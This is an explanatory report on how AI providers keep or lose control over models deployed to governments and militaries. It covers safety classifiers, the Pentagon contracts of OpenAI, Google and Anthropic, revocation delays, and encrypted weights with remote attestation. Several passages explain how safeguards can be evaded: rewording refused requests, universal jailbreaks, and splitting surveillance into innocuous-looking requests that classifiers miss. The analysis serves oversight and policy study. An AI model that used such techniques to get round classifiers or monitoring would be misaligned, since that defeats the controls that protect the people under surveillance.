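A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, using its weights to calculate which piece is likely to come next. To teach it to refuse, developers train it on harmful requests and reward answers that decline them, until refusal becomes the likely continuation. No separate component inspects the request. Because refusal is only likely, rewording a refused request sometimes gets an answer. Operators can also make the model more or less likely to refuse through the standing instructions they place ahead of every request.

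A safety stack may use one classifier to score requests before they reach the model and another to check answers before they reach the user. Depending on the scores, the software can allow the exchange, block it, record it for review or send the request elsewhere. Whoever runs the stack can tighten a threshold without retraining the model. But the stack only protects routes to the model where someone has installed it.

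When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as a hosted service in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This routing requires software to identify those requests and a second model to answer them. If somebody ran only Fable 5's weights on an isolated server, its trained refusals would still operate, but without the routing, Fable 5 would receive every request.

### Who can change them

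| Form of deployment | Who can change the trained behaviour | Who can change the safety stack |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Provider | Provider |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic, by delivering a new version for AWS to install | AWS, for the checks it runs |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI, by delivering a new version for Microsoft to install | Microsoft |
| Classified enclave | Provider, if the host installs the new version and the government approves | Depends on the contract |
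| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Google | Google |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Google, if whoever runs the site installs the new version | Whoever runs the site decides which updates to install |
| Downloaded weights on own machines | Customer | Customer, who need not run one |

A customer with the weights on its premises can't necessarily retrain them. On the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, the encryption described above should also keep the server's owner from retraining Gemini to remove its refusals.

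A safety stack also becomes outdated if nobody updates it. On a hosted service, the provider can discover a new trick in one customer's traffic and block it for everyone. At an isolated site, the stack stays the same until someone brings in a new version, and users can keep trying to get past it without losing their accounts. They may well succeed. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites a report in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute said they could find universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects) for every system.

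### Claude Gov

A provider can train models to refuse different requests for different customers. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models for American agencies that work with classified material. It said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. An ordinary Claude model presumably treats a document stamped "secret" as a possible leak, which would make it of little use to an analyst who works with such documents. Anthropic could change that behavior without changing other refusals, such as those about nerve agents. Its announcement does not list what Claude Gov still refuses.

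In *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), the blogger thezvi, drawing on public and private sources, reports that Claude Gov also had a safety stack. Classifiers outside the model could refuse a request or flag it for later analysis, and Anthropic engineers working with the customer could monitor queries. If that is right, OpenAI was unfair to Anthropic when it said that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies.

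The account is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's sworn statement that it can do little inside classified systems. Both could be true if the department merely allowed the engineers to watch. As thezvi notes, outsiders do not know whether the contract guaranteed these arrangements or they depended on a good working relationship. If they depended on the relationship, they gave Anthropic no power over a customer that changed its mind.

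### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, after about three days of negotiation, and published an account of it the next day. Under the three red lines OpenAI named, the department would not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

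OpenAI listed several ways to enforce these limits. Its models would run only in the cloud, never on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). OpenAI would run the safety stack, update its classifiers and keep "full discretion" over the stack. It would not supply models without safety training or with guardrails turned off. Engineers with security clearances would help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, though it did not expect to need to.

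The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than its red lines. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not stop the system from directing it. The contract limits the third red line in the same way, covering only high-stakes decisions that already require a human's approval under the same authorities. It also cites the January 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment.

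The contract requires intelligence work to handle private information in compliance with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other listed authorities. It prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". It allows use for domestic law enforcement only as far as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the military as police, and other laws permit.

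Critics found a gap in the surveillance clause within days. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that the clause covered private information but not public information, which can also support mass surveillance that is technically legal. The concern had a basis in practice. According to Transformer, the department's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not think it needed a warrant.

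On 2 March, OpenAI published two more clauses. Under the first, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, called the change a significant improvement in the surveillance terms and noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

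OpenAI also announced that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services. Neither of the new clauses mentions those agencies, so the exclusion rests either on unpublished text or on the department's word. Accounts also differ on what would end the exclusion. Under OpenAI's statement, that would take "a new agreement", while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as requiring "a follow-on modification" to the existing one, which sounds easier to arrange. The wording "like the NSA" also leaves it unclear which other agencies count. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post whose anonymous contributors consulted a national security lawyer, counted eight other intelligence agencies within the department, but it appeared before OpenAI had clearly confirmed any exclusion.

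Lawyers distinguish military operations, under Title 10 of the US Code, from intelligence work, under Title 50. The Defense Intelligence Agency does both, which makes it hard to classify. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that a ban on Title 50 work would not by itself prevent an agency from analysing purchased data under Title 10. The March clause on purchased data therefore probably protects Americans more than excluding the NSA does.

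### What later documents show

On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) repeated a report that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language that month, OpenAI sent links to Altman's earlier statements. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

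The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. (It is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amended OpenAI contract, dated 27 February, with a section headed "System Oversight" that the government blacked out entirely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

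The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the contract called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said the document was not final. A department spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

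Their denials may well be accurate, since drafts get into government files. But OpenAI had signed a document on 6 February accepting some version of that amendment. The contract of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but the text beneath it is blacked out, so the public cannot check what replaced the phrase "minimal refusal". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used".

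OpenAI could fully control the safety stack and still supply a model trained to refuse very little. Its public promise not to supply "non-safety trained models" doesn't rule this out, because a company can give a model safety training and still train it to accept most military requests. OpenAI would then have to rely almost entirely on the classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

There is little public evidence of how the stack performs in practice. The unclassified version of ChatGPT for the military gives a rough idea of how long approvals take. OpenAI announced it on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and the Pentagon approved it on 31 August, after what Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes as months of security testing. Updating a classifier is a much smaller change than adding a new product. But if updates on a classified network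 also need government approval, the usefulness of OpenAI's right to update its classifiers depends on how quickly that approval comes.

The agreement did give OpenAI a larger role than before. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon had previously accessed OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, where the same policies did not apply.

### Google's agreement

In late April 2026, Google amended an existing contract so that the department could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Information reported the terms, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google must help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. In *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, Axios reports that a source confirmed the deal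 allows all lawful use.

The agreement mentions two uses, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". It describes Google's technology as "not intended for" either of them and adds that customers "should not" use it that way. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

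Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reports that Google told Reuters it was providing API access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", with industry-standard practices and terms. Google would run the filters itself on its own infrastructure, but the word "including" also allows for installations that somebody else runs.

The filters can still stop an individual officer who asks for something the department has not approved, but they cannot stop the department itself, because Google has a duty to adjust them when the department asks. Bullock reads the terms as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use the government wants. The language OpenAI has published contains no such duty, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence judged Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available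 evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published a smaller portion of its contract, and that other parts may undermine its assurances.

### Whether OpenAI can verify its red lines

OpenAI said its architecture would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". This is a stronger claim than saying that a breach would be difficult. It requires classifiers that recognise breaches, weapons that cannot work through the cloud, staff who can report what they learn, and authority to act on a discovery, all of which are open to doubt.

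Classifiers read requests and answers, but whether a use crosses a red line often depends on facts found in neither. A record with a phone number, a place and a time may not show whether the phone's owner is American, or whether the military bought the record. The word "intentionally" also makes violations harder to detect. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that compliance may come to depend on how the department characterises a task. If a search aimed at foreigners also turns up information about Americans, the department can say that it did not intend to surveil the Americans, and no classifier can determine its intent from the text.

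Surveillance can also be made up of tasks that look harmless. Location, spending and search history each reveal a little about a person, and together they reveal a great deal. The model could extract place names from a travel record in one request and summarise someone's posts in another, while ordinary database software outside the model combines the results under the person's name. OpenAI's classifiers would then process only what looks like clerical work, because the profile is assembled elsewhere.

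OpenAI's best technical answer is that mass surveillance needs an enormous number of requests, so a classifier can miss most of them and still detect the programme. If an agency sent one request about each of three million people and the classifier recognised one in a thousand, it would still raise 3,000 flags.

This works if the misses are more or less random. But if the classifier misses a request because it looks like office work, it will probably miss the other 2,999,999 for the same reason. Lawful intelligence work would also set off false alarms. If the department sent ten million legitimate requests and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be 10,000 false flags alongside the 3,000 real ones, and somebody with a clearance would have to sort them. The stack could plausibly catch a crude mass-profiling programme with undisguised requests for loyalty scores, but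 the absence of an alarm would not verify that no such programme existed.

The classifiers' designers also need to decide what counts as surveillance. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, described how an unscrupulous lawyer for the department might read the March amendment. The lawyer could argue that FISA defines surveillance as intercepting communications, so analysing purchased data would not count. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single query about who carried a certain phone on a certain street on one day would not count either. Carson thought the new language was an improvement if the department carried it out in good faith. OpenAI can build its classifiers around a broader meaning of surveillance, but the department could then object that they block permitted work.

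OpenAI staff defended the agreement before it was amended. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, wrote that the department had not asked for help with bulk data from brokers, that the agreement did not permit such help, and that both sides interpreted it this way. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, conceded that the company could not protect against an agency buying data sets, but said the contract contained a binding prohibition on mass domestic surveillance. Transformer asked for the relevant clause and did not get it. The text of 2 March partly addresses this by specifying what the department may not do with purchased data, but it doesn't make such use any easier for a classifier to detect.

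OpenAI argues that its agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would require edge deployment, which the agreement excludes. Astral Codex Ten replies that an AI in the cloud can steer a weapon, just as a person can fly a drone from far away. The exclusion may also have little practical effect. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to embed in something like a drone, and thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the clause made no difference because any such use would run in the cloud anyway.

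The exclusion rules out one dangerous design, a weapon that carries the model on board and keeps choosing targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link. It also routes requests through a place where classifiers can read them. But a model in a data centre could still rank targets for other machines to strike. The stack would receive the list of targets, and perhaps a note that an officer had approved it, but would have no way to measure how carefully the officer had looked at the list.

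OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to tell whether the department is following the usage policy, if they are present where the model is used. The contract of 27 February allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The Intercept describes their job as helping government employees install and use the system, which is different from approving what the system does. Tillipman reports that Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions". The national security lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the department would keep OpenAI personnel meaningfully involved in sensitive settings.

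OpenAI pays these engineers, but the government grants their clearances and decides which rooms and systems they may access. Secrecy rules may also stop them from telling the company what they see. Their presence probably deters some misuse, since officers may behave differently with outsiders nearby. But OpenAI can rely on them for information only if the contract guarantees them access and a way to report.

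Even if a classifier correctly flags a mass analysis of Americans' data that crosses OpenAI's red line, it may be unclear whether OpenAI has the authority to block it when the government considers it lawful. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because it can prevent a use, whereas a contractual remedy usually comes afterwards. But she asks which provision controls if the stack blocks something that the "all lawful purposes" term permits. In a January memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

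Astral Codex Ten could not see how OpenAI's methods would work unless the company is allowed to block some lawful uses, and noted that Barak had suggested it is. If so, that permission is the most important term in the agreement, and OpenAI has not published the clause that grants it. Altman sounded less confident. He hoped that OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would want to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the department wanted. If he is right, OpenAI's control over its safety stack depends partly on how much better its models are than xAI's. The contract's "System Oversight" section may protect that control more firmly, but the government has not released the text.

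## Stopping a customer's use

A provider that learns a customer is breaking its usage policy can try to revoke the customer's use of the model, either by technical means or by ending the customer's right to use it. Some forms of revocation take effect within minutes, while others take months or depend on the customer's cooperation.

### From a disabled key to an ended contract

The quickest measure is to suspend the customer's account or disable its key, the code its software sends with every request, so that the next request fails. A provider can easily reverse a suspension, so it can act before it is certain that the customer broke the policy. But suspending an account stops everything the customer does with it. A ministry that uses the model to profile dissidents in one office and schedule vaccinations in another would lose access for both.

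If a customer divides its work among several subscriptions, a cloud company can disable one and leave the others running, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence ministry. The customer may then move the work to another subscription.

A provider can refuse to renew a contract without accusing the customer of anything or proving a breach, but the refusal takes effect only when the contract expires, which may be years away. Withholding new versions leaves the customer with the model it already has. Ending the contract removes the customer's right to use the model. On a hosted service, the provider can enforce this by closing the account. On the customer's own machines, the model keeps running unless its software contains a licence or key that expires, so the provider may have to sue to stop its use. The provider would struggle to prove to a court that a government was still running a model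 on a secret network.

Whoever controls a model can switch it off within minutes under almost any form of deployment. The forms differ mainly in who has that control and in what the provider can do if that party refuses to switch the model off.

| Form of deployment | Quickest way to stop use | Who must act | What the provider can do if that party refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Disable the key or account | Provider | The provider needs nobody else |
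| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud | Suspend the account | Amazon or Google | Press the host, or withhold new versions from all the host's customers |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Suspend the account or disable a subscription | Microsoft | The same |
| Classified enclave through a contractor | Switch the model off inside the enclave | Government, contractor or cloud company | Withhold new versions or end the contract |
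| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Stop answering the heartbeat, which shuts the model down after thirty minutes | Google | Google needs nobody else |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Switch the model off on site | Whoever runs the site | Withhold new versions or end the contract |
| Downloaded weights on own machines | Delete the copy | Customer | Go to court |

### How long misuse continues

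A simple sum shows where enforcement loses time:

time of continued misuse = delay in detection + delay in decision + delay in cut-off

The time needed to stop a customer's use runs from the first forbidden use until the customer can no longer use the model. The numbers below are invented but fit the arrangements described so far. In the hosted case, a classifier flags the traffic and the provider's staff review it. In the enclave, the provider learns of the misuse from a leak, argues internally about what to do, and then asks the customer to remove the model.

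| Delay | Hosted API | Model installed in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 days | 300 days |
| Decision | 2 days | 30 days |
| Cut-off | A few minutes | 180 days if the customer cooperates; no limit if it refuses |
| Total | About 5 days | 510 days, or no limit |

Suppose the agency misuses the model to profile three million residents at 100,000 a day, which takes thirty days. On the hosted API, the provider stops the job after about 500,000 profiles, a sixth of the total. In the enclave, the agency finishes 270 days before the provider hears of it, so removing the model protects none of those residents. Revocation can interrupt only a project that lasts longer than the three delays combined, so it works better against a permanent surveillance programme than against a single large job.

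If the customer refuses to remove the model, use can continue indefinitely after the provider decides to stop it, so the provider gains nothing by detecting the misuse sooner or deciding faster. On a hosted service, the provider can cut off access almost immediately, and detection is usually the problem. In the Microsoft case, the alleged surveillance had run for roughly a thousand days before The Guardian's article, and Microsoft took fifty more to decide. The decision therefore took about five per cent of the total time, and disabling the subscriptions took almost none.

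Providers have good reason to take time deciding whether to suspend a customer, at least when the suspected misuse does not put lives in immediate danger. Suspending every customer at the first flag would be faster, but in the earlier example of classifiers on a classified network, false flags outnumbered real ones by more than three to one, so automatic suspension would mostly hit customers who had done nothing wrong. If one of them is a hospital, a mistaken suspension could do more harm than several days of another customer's fraud.

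The sum also excludes any misuse that continues on another provider's model, because it measures only how long the customer misuses one provider's. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon.

### Withheld updates as slow leverage

A provider that can't switch a model off can still refuse to supply the next one. The installed model's weights stay the same, so it will summarise intelligence reports as well next year as it does today. The refusal affects the customer only gradually, as the model falls behind those that rivals and adversaries use.

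The pressure can still build quickly because new versions appear often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and was on version 5.2 by early November, so a customer that lost its updates in June would have been two versions behind within five months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, said in September that the leading model changes every month and perhaps every week, according to Vincent. A military that believes this will not want to keep using an old model for long.

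However, an agency in the middle of a forbidden project may not need a better model if the installed version can already score residents for loyalty. A customer who does want a better model can buy one from a competitor. The threat to withhold future models is strongest against a customer who values them highly and can't get comparable ones elsewhere.

Withholding updates can also reduce safety, because new versions may fix the safety stack as well as add abilities. A provider that stops supplying them leaves a customer it distrusts with filters that become easier to get around over time. It could supply the fixes without the better model, but it would lose some of its leverage. A customer may also come to see a supplier's control over updates as a danger in itself, and American courts have had to consider whether it is one.

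### The Pentagon's move off Claude

The best evidence on how long it takes to remove an installed model comes from the Pentagon, a customer that wanted to leave. In mid-February 2026, before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, a senior official told Axios that any separation would need "an orderly replacement". In early March, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg that removing it would be "painful for all involved".

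The defence department found another supplier much faster than it removed Claude from working systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, as Scientific American noted. On 5 March, a defence official said the department's finding against Anthropic took effect immediately, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that American forces were still using Claude in operations in Iran.

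The next day, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo ordering commanders to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes the memo's claim that the company's AI posed an "unacceptable supply chain risk" in all of the department's systems and networks. Yet the memo gave commanders 180 days to remove the products, and the department was relying on the company's AI in a war at the time.

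The memo also let units apply to keep Claude past the deadline for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", if they submitted a plan for reducing the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that the department meant to grant these exemptions only in rare and extraordinary circumstances. Later that month, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the work in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

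The deadline moved twice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth originally allowed six months, which would have ended on 27 August. The March memo implied 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The second memo was nearly identical to the first but omitted the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. A week earlier, a federal court in California had temporarily blocked one of the department's two designations of the company, which may explain the change.

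On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael said the transition was about 90% complete and that he expected it to be finished by the end of the month. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of Claude under the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told the CBS programme *Face the Nation* that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he described the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

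Both men had reasons to describe the move as a success. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Neither statement proves that the move was complete, and some units may have kept Claude under an exemption. But Palantir runs Maven, the largest known military use of Claude, and Sankar, as its technology chief, was in a good position to know whether Maven still used Claude.

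The cut-off delay in the sum above was therefore less than six and a half months for about 90% of the work, and some months shorter for Maven. The rest took up to seven and a half months, if Sankar is right. This customer wanted to stop using Claude, and one that wanted to keep a model would presumably take longer to remove it at a provider's request.

But the department could have moved faster. It was fighting a war and chose to keep a working tool until it had a replacement. If engineers had discovered that Claude was sending secrets abroad, they could probably have shut it off the same day and accepted the disruption. The delay therefore shows how long a large organisation takes to replace a model without losing the work that depends on it. A provider that asks a military customer to stop should expect the customer to propose that timetable, because it will want a replacement first.

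### Dependence on one supplier

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never challenged the department's "fundamental prerogative" to choose its contractors. The department's right to leave was therefore never in dispute, but at first it could not leave quickly. Michael acknowledged this in September when he told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. He worried that the one supplier might have fallen behind its rivals.

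This dependence gave Anthropic several more months as a supplier, but there is little sign that it gave the company any control over what the military did with Claude in that time. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March that Anthropic would keep providing its products for as long as the government permitted, so nobody tested whether the company could have withdrawn Claude from the classified networks against the government's wishes. Withdrawing it in the middle of a war might have endangered soldiers, and it would have confirmed the department's fear that a supplier could fail it at a critical moment.

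A provider's threat to cut off a customer is credible only if the provider is willing to carry it out. The more the customer depends on the model, the more a sudden cut-off harms people who had no part in the misuse, and the harder it is to justify. Cutting off a customer who barely depends on the model is easy to justify but has little effect. A cut-off probably works best when losing the model would be a serious nuisance but not an emergency.

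The Pentagon has since moved away from that middle ground by buying from several companies at once. Sankar said people who build applications on the new system choose the models themselves. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than either. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and combatant commanders were also calling small defence AI companies by April.

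Being able to switch suppliers is sensible procurement for any large buyer, but it weakens every supplier's ability to enforce its own rules. If OpenAI withdrew over a breach of its red lines, users could switch to Grok or Gemini, perhaps within days, because the new system is built for switching. Suppliers could regain leverage by insisting on the same limits, but Google and xAI have shown little interest in doing so, and an agreement among competitors could raise antitrust problems. The customer can also keep in reserve a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, such as Nemotron, which no supplier can withdraw.

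### Contracts that forbid the supplier to stop

A customer can also protect its access to a hosted service by contract. The best-known example is Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon have sold cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. It includes data centres inside Israel. When the companies won the contract, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry told reporters that the tender did not allow them to shut off services in response to a boycott.

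In October 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including what they described as a final version of Israel's agreement with Google and Amazon. They reported that the companies may not suspend or withdraw Israel's access to their technology, even if the government breaks their terms of service. A company that suspended or withdrew access would face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. According to the investigation, Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push the companies to cut Israel off.

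Before it signed the contract, Google expected that it would not be permitted to restrict what kinds of services and information the government, including the defence ministry and the security service, moved to Google's cloud. It also expected to have very little visibility into what the ministry and the security service did there, according to an internal assessment that The Intercept reported on in May 2025.

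Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, but they were responding to another part of the investigation, about secret signals to Israel when foreign courts demand its data. On the use of the cloud, Google has maintained that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, and that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks related to weapons or intelligence.

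Google's statement and the leaked documents could both be accurate. The policy could apply to an Israeli ministry even if the contract bars Google from suspending the ministry's account for violating it. Google could still tell the ministry that it had violated the policy, and perhaps claim damages. The public cannot be certain without the full contract, but the reported ban on suspension seems likely to be real, because the leaked documents match both what the finance ministry's lawyer described in 2021 and Google's own assessment. Neither company's published reply directly denies the ban.

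Such a clause takes away the supplier's right to stop the service, but Google or Amazon could presumably still disable the accounts and pay the penalties. The data centres are in Israel, however, where courts could order the companies to restore the service and the police could enforce the order. The contract would also have prohibited what Microsoft did in September 2025. If Unit 8200 did plan to move its recordings to Amazon, this clause may have been one reason.

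### Losing access without breaking the policy

A provider may also cut off a customer for reasons other than a breach of its usage policy. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in regions where it does not sell its products, such as China, wherever the companies operate. The rule covers any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions. Anthropic argued that such owners may have to share data or cooperate with their governments' intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad had offered a way around its earlier restrictions.

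A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm could therefore lose access to Claude without sending a forbidden request. Anthropic can enforce an ownership rule more easily than a ban on surveillance, because it can look up a customer's owners without reading any prompts. But ownership can be hard to trace through several layers of holding companies, and a barred firm can replace a closed account within minutes by opening another under a different name. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its models' abilities.

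A government can also force a supplier to act. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians took this as proof that the US government could shut down a European institution.

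Microsoft disputes that reading. It says it never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". The AP had written only about Khan's address, so the two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. They don't establish whether Microsoft's staff or the court's administrators disconnected Khan, since Microsoft's wording fits either. Either way, he lost his account because of a US government decision, not because of the court's own rules.

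Two weeks before the AP's article, Microsoft had promised European governments that it would go to court to fight any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also planned to store copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost in court. Despite these commitments, Microsoft may still have to obey such an order. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

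The court's problem was with email, but a ministry that builds its casework around a hosted model has the same problem. It may intend to obey the usage policy and still worry about being cut off over sanctions, a change in the provider's ownership rules, or a quarrel like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Running the model on its own premises, without a connection that the provider controls, protects it from all of these. But the provider then can't cut the ministry off for breaking the policy either, because every kind of cut-off relies on the same account, key or heartbeat signal.

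A request for private deployment is poor evidence that a customer plans to misuse the model, because honest customers also have good reasons to make one. Each well-publicised cut-off gives them another reason, even if most people would consider the cut-off justified. When Microsoft enforced its terms by disabling Israeli defence ministry subscriptions, every other defence ministry on its cloud could see that Microsoft might do the same to them.

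## Keeping control on machines the provider does not run

A provider can keep some control over a model even when the machine is in the customer's building. Before delivery, it can encrypt the weights and keep the key, set an end date for the customer's permission to run them, or build in a log that an outsider can check later. Google already sells the first option, while the others are mostly prototypes and proposals.

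### Encrypted weights and a key held elsewhere

Encrypting the weights on a disk protects them only until someone runs the model, because the processor needs the unencrypted weights to calculate an answer. Confidential computing protects them while the model runs by keeping it in a protected area of the processor, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that such chips have keys fused into them, which they use to encrypt all data leaving the processor. Even the machine's operating system can't read what is inside the enclave.

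Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a provider could deliver a model this way, including to a customer's own premises. (Pattern Labs is a security company that works with AI developers.) In simplified form, the procedure has five steps:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and delivers the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. The customer's machine starts a small program inside the enclave, whose only job is to load and run the model. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this program and of the software that started the machine.
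3. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprints and a new public key, made for this occasion. This is the remote attestation.
4. The program sends the document to a key server, a computer that holds the key to the weights. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
5. If they match, the key server encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it. The enclave then decrypts the weights and runs the model.

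Whoever sets the key server's rules can refuse the key the next time the machine needs it, usually after a restart. Stopping a running model sooner requires re-verifying the machine at intervals, as Google's connected product does with its heartbeat.

The same check can prevent a customer from running the model without the provider's safety software. If the approved software includes the provider's classifiers, removing them changes the program's fingerprint, and the customer does not get the key to the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* raises the possibility of also requiring a safety classifier's signature before the model will run. Anthropic called this early research and did not promise a product.

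A successful attestation proves that genuine hardware is running a particular program. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever runs the key server and the people who wrote the program. The provider worries that the program might leak the weights, and the customer that it might leak the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code. They also recommend a build process that gives everyone an identical program, so each party can check that the machine is running the code they read.

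This protection is weaker when the customer has physical possession of the machine. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), enclaves are designed to resist hostile software, not a person with access to the hardware, so someone has to assess the machine's physical security separately. Anthropic said it would rely on its computing suppliers to guard the data centre. On a customer's premises, the guards work for the customer, whose use of the model the provider is trying to control. A bank with a reputation to protect probably won't try to extract the model, but a provider can be less sure of a government with its own hardware specialists.

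### What companies sell now

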